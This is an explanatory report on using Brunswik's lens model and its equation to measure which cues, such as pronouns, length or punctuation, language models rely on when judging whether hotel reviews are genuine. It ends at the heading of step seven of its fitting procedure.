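# Brunswik's Lens Model as a Measure of Which Cues an AI Model Uses

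## Brunswik's lens model and its parts

The lens model, from the psychology of judgment, describes how a judge estimates something unobservable from observable but unreliable signs. Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), a psychologist who worked in Vienna and later at Berkeley, developed it to study perception. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, describes its later application to physicians, investors, weather forecasters and personnel staff. More recently, researchers have also put trained AI models in the judge's place to try to learn which properties of a case a model's answers depend on.

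A language model could be asked whether the writer of a hotel review really stayed at the hotel. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) assembled suitable test reviews in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of twenty Chicago hotels and paid 400 online workers a dollar each to invent a glowing review of one of the same hotels, as if the hotel's marketing department had asked for it. Three students who judged 160 of these reviews got between 53% and 62% right. A classifier trained on word sequences and psychological word categories reached nearly 90%, so the reviews contain a good deal of information that the students did not use.

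In Brunswik's vocabulary, whether the writer stayed at the hotel is the *criterion*: the true state of the world that the judge is trying to infer. Machine learning calls it the label or ground truth. A *cue* is an observable property of a case that may carry information about the criterion, such as the length of the review, the rate of "I" and "my", or the mention of a nearby street. Three correlations then describe the situation, each running from −1 to 1:

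- The *ecological validity* of a cue is its correlation with the criterion across a stated set of cases.
- *Cue utilization* is the relation between a cue and the judgments. The classical method measures it by a correlation or a regression weight.
- *Achievement*, written r_a, is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.

The model is named for how it is usually drawn. Lines spread from the criterion on the left to a column of cues in the middle, then converge on the judgment on the right, much as a convex lens gathers light. The lens model equation relates achievement to the two sides of the model.

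A cue's validity depends on the set of cases. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) lists "hotel", "Chicago" and "millennium" among the words that point to an invented review of a Chicago hotel, and "location", "street" and "river" among those that point to a genuine one. In reviews of Houston hotels, the word "Chicago" would hardly occur, so it would lose whatever validity it had.

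### Available, valid and used cues

The cues present in a case, the cues that are informative and the cues a judge relies on can differ. For example, Ott and colleagues chose their genuine reviews to match the invented ones in length, so length is available to any judge but almost uninformative. A judge can still rely on it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, fitted the lens model to several language models on an enlarged version of this collection and found that the finished assistants' answers correlated with length and not with first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue on the list.

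A judge can also be right for a bad reason. In an invented example, a model judges 100 genuine and 100 fake reviews. A street or landmark appears in 70 of the genuine reviews and 30 of the fakes, which gives that cue a validity of .40. Curly apostrophes appear in 90 genuine reviews and 10 fakes, a validity of .80, because the genuine reviews came from a web page that sets apostrophes curly and the fakes came from a form that leaves them straight. A model that answers "genuine" whenever a review has a curly apostrophe gets 180 of 200 right, and its achievement is .80. That score doesn't show that the model would call every review fake if they all came through the form with straight apostrophes.

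In this report, "ecological validity" always means the correlation between a cue and the criterion, which does not change with the analyst's list of cues. Some introductions instead define it as a regression weight, the weight a cue receives when a linear formula predicts the criterion from all the listed cues at once. That weight can change when the list does. In the same file, the landmark cue has a correlation of .40 with the criterion. If landmarks and apostrophes occur independently within each class, its standardized regression weight is only about .16 once apostrophes are in the formula, because apostrophes already account for part of what landmarks predict.

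### From perception to regression

Brunswik called his theory *probabilistic functionalism* and set it out in the 1940s and 1950s. It holds that behavior aims at some end in a world where no cue is fully dependable, so psychology should study the organism and its environment together and measure how well the organism copes. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) traces the idea to his work on perception. People judge an object's size fairly well at different distances, even though its image on the retina shrinks as it recedes, and they can do this only by combining several fallible cues. The lens metaphor came from his colleague Fritz Heider, and Kaufmann and colleagues consider it somewhat misleading to credit Brunswik alone.

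Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's at Berkeley, turned the lens model into a statistical method. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe the study at the center of his 1955 paper. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test served as the criterion. One linear regression predicted the IQ scores from four Rorschach cues. Ten others each predicted one clinician's estimates from the same cues. Comparing each clinician's weights with those in the IQ regression showed that some clinicians used invalid cues and others neglected valid ones. Regressions fitted on 39 patients also predicted the clinicians' estimates for the other 39 well, with a median correlation of .85.

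This procedure has two names, both from outside Brunswik's school. Bottenberg and Christal coined "policy capturing" in 1961, and Christal introduced "judgment analysis" in 1963. A judge's *captured weights* are the weights from regressing that judge's answers on a list of cues. Much of the later work dropped the environment side, often because no criterion was available, and only described how judges weighted the cues. That version can reveal disagreement between judges but not whether any of them weights the cues well. AI researchers often do have a criterion, since many test sets come with labels.

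Researchers disagreed about how literally to take the regression before it was used on neural networks. In 1964 Hammond and his coauthors wrote that the clinicians' inferences were nearly identical to multiple regression "both in function and in content". Dhami and Mumpower report that by 1996 he counted his emphasis on regression among his sins and pointed out that the lens model doesn't require it. A formula that reproduces a judge's answers may have little in common with the process that produced them, which is worth remembering when the judge is a model with billions of parameters.

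### Substitutable cues and representative cases

Brunswik thought that the most basic fact about judgment was that cues can stand in for one another. *Vicarious Mediation and Vicarious Functioning* (Adelman, Dhami and Kaufmann, 2025) distinguishes two forms of this substitutability. *Vicarious mediation* is substitutability in the task. For example, a guest who really stayed at a hotel may mention the street, the size of the bathroom or the rate paid, and any of these can indicate a real visit. *Vicarious functioning* is substitutability in the judge, who relies on the mention of the bathroom's size when the street isn't mentioned. The paper's example from nature is the pigeon, which navigates by the sun but switches to magnetic lines of force when it is cloudy.

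Captured weights poorly describe a judge who switches between cues, because a regression assigns each cue one weight for the whole set of cases. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026) make this objection to the regression form of the lens model in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*. They add that it cannot show how a learner's reliance on cues changes with experience. This second objection matters less for a network whose parameters no longer change, but the first applies in full, since a fixed network can still ignore the bathroom unless the street is absent.

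If judges adapt to an environment in which cues overlap and replace each other, an experiment that removes the overlap may destroy the behavior under study. Brunswik therefore proposed *representative design*, in which the experimenter samples cases from the environment to which the conclusions will apply. In his own study, published in 1944, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at, 180 times in all. The usual alternative, systematic design, varies one or a few factors and holds the rest constant or crosses them in every combination. Brunswik objected that crossing produces combinations that never occur in nature.

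Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, reduces the principle to the ordinary sampling rule that one may generalize only to the kinds of circumstances one has sampled. Hammond complains that psychologists apply this rule to people but forget it for situations, as when they test hundreds of participants on the traits of a single person and then report on how people perceive people. AI researchers are tempted to do much the same by testing dozens of models on one convenient dataset. The Chicago collection supports conclusions about praise for popular hotels, with fakes by paid amateurs, but extending them to hostile reviews by a competitor or fakes written by another language model would require further evidence. Even Brunswik's followers have often neglected the principle, and Dhami and Mumpower note that few studies of captured judgments have used representative cases.

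"Ecological validity" now more commonly means how far an experiment's findings hold outside the laboratory. Hammond regards this second meaning as a corruption of Brunswik's term. *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"* traces this usage to the psychologist Martin Orne and accepts both meanings as legitimate. To avoid confusing the two meanings, this report uses the term "representative design" when discussing whether findings carry over to other cases.

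### A few terms from machine learning

The *input* is everything a model receives for one case. For a language model, this is the instruction, the review and the question, split into words and pieces of words. A cue is a property of the input that an analyst measures, and the network need not compute anything that corresponds to it. A *learned feature* is a pattern in the network's internal activity that develops through training and responds to some property of the input. Machine-learning researchers often use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to wrongly infer from "this text has long words" that "the network registers long words".

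A *graded output* carries more information than a bare answer. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, so an analyst can compare the probabilities of "genuine" and "deceptive" directly. The usual measure is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of their ratio. Probabilities of .60 and .20 give ln 3, about 1.10, and probabilities of .41 and .39 give about 0.05. The answer is "genuine" for both reviews, but the two probabilities are nearly equal for the second, and a regression can use that difference.

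A *pretrained*, or base, language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, first by training it to imitate example dialogues and then by optimizing its answers for human or AI preferences. A researcher can treat the two versions as two judges of the same cases and attribute any difference between them to post-training alone.

### Tracking a cue and using it

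Street names and landmarks have no effect on the model that answers "genuine" whenever a review contains a curly apostrophe. Its answers still correlate with them at .32 across the 200 reviews, because genuine reviews tend to have both landmarks and curly apostrophes. An analyst who had listed landmarks but had not thought of punctuation would calculate correctly and still report, wrongly, that the model gives some weight to local detail.

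The model *tracks* landmarks but does not *use* them. A judge tracks a cue if its outputs vary with the cue across cases, for whatever reason, and uses the cue if changing only that cue changes its output. Deleting the street name from a review leaves this model's answer unchanged, but straightening the apostrophes changes a "genuine" answer to "deceptive". Brunswik's term "cue utilization" suggests causation, but a correlation between cue and judgment establishes only tracking. Adelman and colleagues consider the extreme case in which two cues are perfectly correlated. Judges relying on different cues then succeed equally well, and they cannot be distinguished by their answers in that environment, however much data is collected.

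A model can also use a cue that shows no correlation with its answers. For example, it might treat exclamation marks as a sign of sincerity in angry reviews and of fakery in enthusiastic ones. In a balanced mix of the two, the correlation between exclamation marks and answers could be zero even if every edit to the punctuation changed the output. A cue that never varies in the sample will also show no correlation, even if the model would respond strongly to a change in it.

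Representative design makes it harder to distinguish tracking a cue from using it, because it deliberately keeps the natural correlations between cues. Editing one cue at a time separates tracking from using, but it can produce reviews that nobody would write, the kind of case Brunswik distrusted. He preferred to sample naturally and then separate the cues by partial correlation, which can account only for cues that researchers have measured. Laubrock accepts that, for language models, lens analysis shows which text properties the answers follow but not which ones cause them.

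## The lens model equation

A judge's achievement doesn't show why the judge did well or badly. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, list a study of four weather forecasters whose temperature forecasts correlated at .96 with the temperatures that followed. Their precipitation forecasts correlated at only .74 for the next 12 hours and .71 for the next 24. They may have misread the signs of rain, or rain may be harder to predict from the information they had. The lens model equation lets a researcher tell these explanations apart by splitting achievement into components that belong to the task and components that belong to the judge.

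Three papers published in 1964 established the equation. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch worked on experiments in which people learn to predict something from several cues, and argued that nobody can evaluate a person's achievement, or compare it across tasks, without knowing the limits that each task imposes. Hammond, Hursch and Todd analyzed the judgments of clinicians in the same way. Tucker then simplified the algebra into the form that researchers still use:

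r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The left side is achievement. *Environmental predictability*, R_e, measures how well a linear combination of the listed cues predicts the criterion, and the *linear fit of the judge*, R_s, measures how well a linear combination of the same cues predicts the judgments. The *matching index*, G, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. *Residual agreement*, C, is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions.

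### Deriving the equation

Take a set of cases for which the analyst has the criterion, the judgments and the cues. Rescale the criterion and the judgments so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of one, which makes their covariance equal to their correlation, r_a. Then fit two ordinary least-squares regressions with the same cues, one to the criterion (Y_e) and one to the judgments (Y_s). Each regression divides its variable into a prediction Ŷ, which is a weighted sum of the cues, and a residual Z:

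Y_e = Ŷ_e + Z_e

Y_s = Ŷ_s + Z_s

The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances of their parts, so

r_a = cov(Ŷ_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(Ŷ_e, Z_s) + cov(Z_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(Z_e, Z_s)

The two middle terms each pair a prediction from one regression with a residual from the other, and both are zero. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared residuals. If the residuals correlated with a cue, changing that cue's weight slightly would reduce this sum, so they must be uncorrelated with every cue. Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s are both weighted sums of the same cues, so the residuals from either regression are uncorrelated with both predictions.

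The first and last terms remain. Each is a covariance, which equals a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Since R_e² is the share of the criterion's variance that the regression reproduces, Ŷ_e has a standard deviation of R_e and Z_e has one of √(1 − R_e²). The same holds on the judge's side, with R_s in place of R_e. The first term is therefore G·R_e·R_s and the last is C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

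These steps do not depend on how the judge thinks. The equation balances for any set of numbers, including the answers of a judge who follows a highly nonlinear rule, so the fact that it balances is not evidence that the judge adds up cues. However, both regressions must use the same cues and the same cases. If an analyst estimates the weights on half of the cases and applies them to the other half, the middle terms will usually differ somewhat from zero.

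G can also be written in terms of the regression weights. Let β_e be the column of weights that predict the criterion, β_s the column that predict the judgments, and Σ the covariance matrix of the cues, a table with each cue's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of cues elsewhere. Then

G = β_e′Σβ_s / √(β_e′Σβ_e · β_s′Σβ_s)

The numerator is the covariance of the two sets of predictions, and the terms under the root are their variances. Castellan (1973), in *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, wrote the whole linear model in this kind of matrix notation. Doubling all of a judge's weights leaves G unchanged, so G reflects the weights' relative sizes but not their overall size.

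### A worked example

Suppose a judge reads hotel reviews and estimates the satisfaction score that each guest privately gave the hotel. The analyst measures two cues, how warmly the review describes the staff and how warmly it describes the room. Both cues are standardized and uncorrelated, so Σ drops out of the formulas. The regression for the guests' scores gives the staff cue a weight of .6 and the room cue a weight of .3. The regression for the judge's estimates gives the staff cue .2 and the room cue .8.

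- R_e = √(.6² + .3²) = √.45 = .67
- R_s = √(.2² + .8²) = √.68 = .82
- G = (.6 × .2 + .3 × .8) / √(.45 × .68) = .36 / .553 = .65

If C is zero, achievement is .65 × .67 × .82 = .36.

R_e describes the task. With the best possible weights, a linear formula based on these two cues would correlate at .67 with the guests' scores. The judge's achievement of .36 is well below that, but it would be unfair to expect .9 from anyone who could only combine these cues linearly. G and R_s show where the shortfall comes from. If the judge balanced staff and room correctly, with all else unchanged, G would be 1 and achievement would be .55. If the judge instead kept the lopsided weights but applied them with perfect consistency, R_s would be 1 and achievement would be .44. Getting this judge to pay more attention to the staff would therefore help more than making the judge more consistent.

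The equation does not include the weights of the individual cues, as Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer note in *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (2015), a study of how listeners infer emotion from voices. A G of .65 shows that the judge and the environment weight the cues differently, but the analyst has to compare the two pairs of weights to find that the judge gives the room too much weight.

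G also depends on how the cues correlate. If warmth toward the staff and warmth toward the room had a correlation of .5, the same weights would give a G of .87. The judge would look much better matched to the task without having changed, because a review that praises the room would usually praise the staff too. A high G is therefore weak evidence of correct weights unless the cues are nearly independent.

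### Consistency and residual agreement in people

Psychologists usually call R_s "consistency" or "cognitive control", on the assumption that a person has a rule for combining cues and applies it unevenly. In their introduction to the lens model, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people who see identical cues again often give a different judgment. But R_s doesn't measure repeatability directly. A person who applied a curved rule and always gave the same answer to the same case would still have an R_s below 1, because a linear formula can't reproduce a curve. An analyst can distinguish inconsistency from a curved rule by presenting some cases twice and checking whether the answers agree. If a network always returns the same output for the same input, inconsistency can't explain an R_s below 1, so R_s and C have to be interpreted differently.

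C is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions. If C is .3 in the hotel example, the second term of the equation is .3 × √.55 × √.32, or about .13, and achievement rises from .36 to .49. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain that C may differ from zero because the analyst has left out a variable or because the judge uses cues nonlinearly. For example, the judge might notice that a guest plans to come back, which neither cue records. Or guests who dislike both the staff and the room might give far lower scores than the sum of the two complaints' separate effects would predict, and the judge might allow for that. C alone can't distinguish these cases.

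A positive C doesn't always reflect knowledge, although some researchers call C "unmodeled knowledge". A judge who relied on an accident of data collection, like the curly apostrophes in the earlier example, would also have a positive C if the analyst hadn't listed punctuation as a cue. C's contribution to achievement depends on how much variance the regressions leave unexplained. When R_e and R_s are both .9, the multiplier on C is .19, so a C of .5 adds less than .1 to achievement.

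### Typical values for people

In the 2007 version of their meta-analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 task environments, with an average of 19 judges per environment and 88 judgments per judge. The means in the first two rows below come from this version. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and reports the same broad findings. The 2013 meta-analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues covers 31 studies and 49 tasks. It omits C because earlier work had found that C was small, averaging .08.

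| Sample | r_a | G | R_e | R_s | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all environments | .55 | .81 | .79 | .80 | .05 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, environments without learning trials | .44 | .70 | .72 | .77 | .09 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected for sampling error only | .39 | .63 | .73 | .77 | – |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected for further artifacts | .45 | .77 | .81 | .85 | – |

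Most of the gap in achievement between the first and third rows probably comes from the choice of studies. In 186 of Karelaia and Hogarth's environments, participants could practice over several blocks of trials, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies that offered ongoing feedback or a chance to learn. When the learning experiments are left out, Karelaia and Hogarth's means come close to the others. For a person who judges cases without being told the answers, an achievement of about .4 is a better baseline than .55.

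The last row estimates what the correlations would be if the criterion and judgments were measured without error. To make this estimate, Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for the unreliability of the judgments, using reported test-retest figures for medicine and business and an assumed reliability of .90 for most other fields. This correction is odd for R_s, because a person's failure to repeat a judgment is much of what "consistency" is supposed to capture, so the uncorrected .77 is closer to how real judges behave.

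Results vary widely around all these averages. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, G ranges from about 0 to 1, with a median of .91. Kaufmann and colleagues found a mean achievement of .50 in business and .22 in psychology, where clinicians in several studies predicted violence by patients or prisoners.

Across Karelaia and Hogarth's environments, achievement correlated at .77 with G, .52 with R_s and .40 with R_e, so differences in how predictable the tasks were do not account for most of the differences in achievement. Neither G nor R_s had an appreciable correlation with R_e, so on average people weighted the cues about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones. They did worse when there were more cues, with G averaging .88 for two or three cues and .71 for more than three. However, all the field studies had more than three cues, so the number of cues is confounded with the difference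 between laboratory and field.

The results for experts show why G and C have to be read together. Experts had a lower mean G than novices (.68 against .83), which on its own suggests that they weighted cues badly, but they also had a higher mean C (.17 against .03). Once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for C and R_e, experts matched the environment about as well as novices and were more consistent. One plausible explanation for experts' higher C is that they use information missing from the researcher's list of cues. Consistent with this, C averaged .03 when experimenters gave judges the cue values and .13 when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves, as readers of a hotel review must.

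### Bootstrapping a judge

A regression fitted to a judge's past answers can replace the judge. Psychologists call this *bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. The analyst regresses the judge's answers on the cues, discards the residuals and uses the predictions as the new judgments. These predictions are often more accurate than the judge's own answers, even though the analyst fits the regression without using the criterion, so its weights contain the same errors as the judge's.

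The equation explains how the copy can beat the judge. The copy follows its own formula perfectly, so its R_s is 1 and its residuals are zero, which leaves an achievement of G·R_e. In the hotel example that is .44, compared with .36 for the judge when C is zero. The copy still gives the room too much weight, and its whole advantage comes from removing the scatter around the judge's own rule. But if C is .3, the judge reaches .49 and beats the copy, because some of that scatter helped predict the guests' scores. With these weights the two are equally accurate when C is about .18. A regression fitted directly to the guests' scores would reach .67 and beat both, but it needs the true scores, and bootstrapping is most attractive when nobody has them.

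Human judges' residuals seem to contain more noise than knowledge. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's environments, G·R_e averages .64 and achievement averages .55. The advantage of G·R_e over achievement was .11 for novices and only .01 for experts, as one would expect if experts' residuals carry more information. Kaufmann and colleagues found an average advantage of .07 when they corrected only for sampling error, and a disadvantage of .03 in business.

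They also report a much larger gain of .23 after their further corrections, but this compares the linear copies' corrected value (.62) with the judges' uncorrected achievement (.39). Against the judges' corrected achievement of .45, the gain would be .17. A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, compared 365 individual judges with their copies. The copies were more accurate overall, but their success varied widely from judge to judge.

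Karelaia and Hogarth also caution that the only real test of a copy is how it performs on cases that weren't used to fit it. G·R_e is calculated from the same cases as the weights, so with many cues and few cases it can overestimate how well the copy would perform in use.

### Yes-or-no judgments

Many judgments are choices between two options, such as "genuine" or "deceptive". An analyst can code them as 1 and 0 and use the ordinary lens model equation. The equation still holds because its derivation doesn't require continuous variables. But a straight line fits such data poorly and can predict values below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting an S-shaped curve whose predictions are probabilities.

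Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, used a logistic version of the equation. They asked 97 nurses and student nurses whether patients were at risk of acute deterioration. The cases came from hospital records, which also showed which patients later died, needed resuscitation or went into intensive care. Each participant judged the same 25 scenarios twice, once on paper and once with a computerized mannequin that breathed, spoke and moaned beside a working monitor. With shorter symbols, the equation they used is

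r_a = G·a_e·a_s + C₁·b_e·b_s + C₂·a_e·b_s + C₃·b_e·a_s

Here a is the standard deviation of a model's predicted probabilities divided by the standard deviation of the actual yes-or-no values, and b is the corresponding ratio for the residuals. The ratio a replaces R_e or R_s. G and C₁ have the same roles as G and C in the linear equation. C₂ is the correlation between the predicted probabilities for the criterion and the residuals of the judge's model, and C₃ is the correlation between the predicted probabilities for the judge and the residuals of the criterion's model.

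These are the two middle terms that were zero in the linear derivation. They reappear with logistic models because the predictions are a curved function of the cues. One model's residuals don't correlate with the cues, but they can correlate with a curved function of them, such as the other model's predictions. If an analyst fits logistic regressions and then uses the two-term equation, the two terms won't add up to the achievement.

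The nurses were less accurate with the mannequin than on paper. G also fell, while the logistic counterpart of R_s stayed about the same, which suggests that the more realistic setting made the nurses weight the signs less well, but not less consistently. The evidence for this is limited because only 20 of the 25 scenarios were distinct, the cues were strongly correlated, and many of the regressions had large standard errors. Yang and colleagues dropped the patient's level of consciousness, the cue that overlapped most with the others, to get usable estimates.

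Another option is to make the judgment itself less coarse. *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* compares linear and logistic regression with methods that adjust each yes or no by the judge's stated confidence. The adjustment gives a hesitant "yes" and a firm "yes" different values, which a linear regression can use. A language model's log-odds provide such a graded judgment without a separate question about confidence.

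### Judges with different cues

The lens model equation can decompose the agreement between two judges if the second judge's answers replace the criterion. The standard form assumes a single list of cues, but the judges may have different information. A doctor may see laboratory results while a nurse sees the patient, or one reader may see a review's layout while another receives only its words. Stewart (1976), in *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation*, removed this restriction by applying a general procedure for splitting a correlation into components.

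Without such an extension, the standard equation can give the wrong achievement. In the hotel example, suppose the analyst predicts the guests' scores from the staff cue alone and the judge's estimates from the room cue alone. The two cues don't correlate, so G is zero. If C is also zero, the equation gives an achievement of zero, although the judge's estimates correlate at .36 with the scores.

The missing agreement is again in the middle terms. The effect of the room is in both the residuals of the guests' scores and the judge's predictions, and it contributes .3 × .8 = .24. The effect of the staff is in the residuals of the judge's estimates and contributes .6 × .2 = .12. Together they account for the whole .36. If the analyst has measured every cue for every case, fitting both regressions to the combined list of cues reduces these terms to zero and returns G to .65.

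## Fitting the lens model to an AI model's outputs

To fit the lens model to an AI model, a researcher needs a table with one row per case, giving the criterion, the AI model's answer and a value for each cue. Two regressions on this table, which take seconds to run, supply every term in the lens model equation. Most mistakes happen while the researcher is building the table. The example in most of the steps below is a language model that judges whether hotel reviews are genuine.

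### 1. Define the criterion and the population of cases

The researcher needs to establish the criterion without asking the model. In Laubrock's main experiments, language models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock could trace every AI-written chat message to the program that generated it, but couldn't rule out that some students had used AI to write theirs. If a tenth of the labels in a balanced sample are wrong at random, every correlation with the criterion shrinks by a fifth, including R_e and achievement. G stays the same, because the errors shrink all the environment's weights by the same proportion.

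The population matters too, partly because correlations depend on how common each class is. If genuine and fake reviews differ by one standard deviation on a cue, its ecological validity is .45 when half the reviews are fake but only .21 when one in twenty is. Researchers drawing conclusions about a booking site should therefore sample fake reviews at the rate they occur there, or weight the cases to match.

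### 2. Sample the cases

Natural cases keep the correlations among cues that will occur in the model's use, and they often come with a known criterion. Constructed cases let the researcher set each cue separately. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used 500 constructed scenarios to test which information sways language models when sources disagree. One part of the test crossed the sources' track records, the quality of the current evidence and the independence of the reports in all eight combinations. The researcher then knows the cue values without coding them, and the cues don't correlate.

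However, an invented case often has no true answer. Zhang and colleagues assigned no correct choice to scenarios in which the conflict stayed unresolved, so they could measure how a model's choice changed with each cue but not the model's achievement. A researcher can still estimate G by taking the environment's weights and the cues' covariances from natural cases and combining them with the captured weights in the matrix formula. This works only if the model weights the cues the same way in invented and natural cases.

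Natural samples also contain few of the most informative cases. In *Representative and Efficient Designs*, McClelland (1999) explains that extreme values of a cue reveal the most about its linear weight, but most natural cases lie near the middle. To learn how a judge trades off two positively correlated cues, the researcher needs cases that are high on one and low on the other, and these are rare. The statistically ideal cases can be absurd, such as an applicant to graduate school with perfect test scores and a grade average of zero. McClelland suggests adding some plausible extremes to a natural sample and then weighting the cases by how representative they are.

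McClelland's main concern was that busy professionals won't judge hundreds of cases. Since a language model will judge that many, a researcher with plenty of natural reviews can use more of them instead of adding extreme cases. Adding extreme cases helps most when the natural collection is small or the unusual combinations themselves matter.

### 3. Choose and code the cues

Researchers usually take cues from earlier research. For the hotel reviews, Laubrock chose 15 cues suggested by Ott and colleagues' work, including the rates of first-person pronouns and spatial details. For the chat messages, the list had 34 text properties, some of which students had named as typical of AI writing. The researcher should finalize the list before looking at the judgments, because picking cues that happen to correlate with the judgments inflates R_s.

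Text statistics, such as word counts, give the same value every time but may not measure the property they are named for. For example, a complaint about a room can contain as many words about the room as a compliment. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that this mismatch can change a study's conclusion. They analyzed 1,396 people's ratings of AI models' responses, using text features designed to match attributes such as creativity and factuality. People who prioritized an attribute did not favor responses that scored higher on the matching text feature, but they did favor responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute. With only the text features, a researcher might have concluded that people's stated priorities were unrelated to their ratings.

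Human coders can take meaning into account, but they disagree. At least two should code a shared set of reviews so that the researcher can measure their agreement, and they should not see the criterion or the model's answers. Another language model can code thousands of reviews cheaply, but its errors may resemble the judge's. If both models mistake sarcasm for praise, the coded warmth will match the judge's answers better than the real warmth does, and the cue's weight will come out too large. Using a coder from a different developer and checking a sample against human coding reduce this risk, though models from different developers can make the same mistakes.

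Random coding errors have the opposite effect. The *reliability* of a coded cue is the share of its variance that reflects the true property, and random errors multiply the cue's correlations by the square root of the reliability. Suppose a cue correlates at .50 with both the criterion and the judgments, and nothing else connects the two. Achievement is then .25. If the reliability is .64, both correlations fall to .40, and the linear term of the lens model equation accounts for only .40 × .40 = .16. The other .09 moves to the residual term, raising C from 0 to about .11. The AI model then appears to use valid information missing from the cue list, when in fact the coders measured a listed cue badly.

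Coding errors can also give weight to a cue that the model ignores. Suppose the same example also had a second cue, which the coders measure perfectly and which correlates at .50 with the true value of the first. The second cue would receive a standardized weight of about .11 in the judge's regression, because it carries some of the information about the first cue that the coders missed.

### 4. Record the outputs

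If the researcher can see the model's next-word probabilities, the log-odds of "genuine" against "deceptive" are usually the best record of its judgment. Otherwise, the researcher can ask for a numerical rating or a one-word answer. One-word answers lose information, especially when most of them are the same. If the log-odds are roughly normally distributed, reducing them to two categories preserves about 80% of their correlation with a cue when the answers split evenly, but less than 60% when nine in ten are the same. Such uneven splits are realistic, since the finished assistants in Laubrock's study called between 83% and 92% of the hotel reviews truthful.

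A language model may treat a word with a space before it and the same word without one as different outputs, so Laubrock added their probabilities. Laubrock also checked the two answers' total probability and excluded conditions from the main statistical comparisons when that total was below 30%. If the total is only 2%, for example, the log-odds compare two words that the model would almost never produce.

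Some models write out their reasoning before answering. Laubrock gave these models an empty reasoning section, so that the next word would be the answer. The resulting weights describe the models when they answer immediately, and the weights might differ if the models reasoned first.

Answers can also depend on the order of the options, so Laubrock presented every text with both orders and averaged the log-odds. If a review gets 1.4 when "genuine" comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, the average is 0.4 and the order shifts the answer by 1.0 in either direction. Using one order throughout wouldn't affect the correlations if this shift were the same for every review, but the researcher can't know that without trying both. Picking an order at random for each review would add noise and lower R_s. A drawback of the average is that it isn't the model's answer to either prompt. In this example,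 the model favors "genuine" with one order and "deceptive" with the other.

Each case should go into a fresh conversation. Otherwise the model's earlier answers become part of the input for later cases, and its judgments are no longer independent.

### 5. Fit the two regressions

Ordinary least squares is a sensible default, even for a yes-or-no criterion, because it keeps the two-term lens model equation exact. Laubrock used linear regressions for both the true classes and the graded judgments. Logistic regression is better if the researcher wants predicted probabilities for bare answers, but then the equation needs the two extra terms from the nurses' study.

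A third option, *ridge regression*, minimizes the squared residuals plus a penalty on the squared weights, which pulls the weights toward zero. The weights vary less from sample to sample and often predict new cases better when there are many overlapping cues. If the cues are standardized and uncorrelated, the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor and leaves G unchanged. If they are correlated, it tends to spread weight among overlapping cues, so a ridge weight is a biased estimate of how a cue relates to the judgments with the other cues held constant. The residuals are also correlated with the predictions, so the middle terms of the derivation no longer drop out. Ridge results alone are therefore a poor guide to a model's weights, and researchers should also report ordinary least squares results.

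The researcher also has to decide which differences among cases the weights should describe. Laubrock centered the cues separately within positive and negative reviews, so that a cue such as emotion words wouldn't merely indicate whether the guest liked the hotel. Chen and colleagues similarly subtracted each conversation's average from their text features, so that they compared only responses to the same prompt.

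### 6. Check the regressions on held-out cases

A regression usually fits the cases used to estimate its weights better than it fits new ones. Even if none of the k cues is related to the judgments, the expected R² across n cases is k/(n − 1). For 34 cues and 300 texts, that is .11, which corresponds to an R of about .34. This also applies to a network that always gives the same answer to the same text, because a long list of cues can still match its residuals by chance.

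Cross-validation shows how much of the fit is due to chance. The researcher divides the cases into, for example, ten groups (folds), estimates the weights on nine of them and predicts the tenth, then repeats this until every case has a prediction. The correlation between these predictions and the criterion is the cross-validated R_e, and the same procedure applied to the judgments gives the cross-validated R_s. With 34 cues and 300 chat messages, Laubrock's R_e fell from .56 to .40. With 15 cues and the much larger set of hotel reviews, it fell only from .56 to .55.

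Related cases have to stay in the same fold. Laubrock's newspaper collection has 103 segments from only 14 articles. Suppose one article is about planning law and full of long words, and the model labels all its segments AI-written for some other reason. If these segments are split between the training and test folds, the regression will link long words to "AI" and predict the test segments well, but that success wouldn't carry over to a new article. Laubrock therefore kept each human original in the same fold as every AI text derived from it, and kept all reviews of a hotel together.

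### 7. Compute the components

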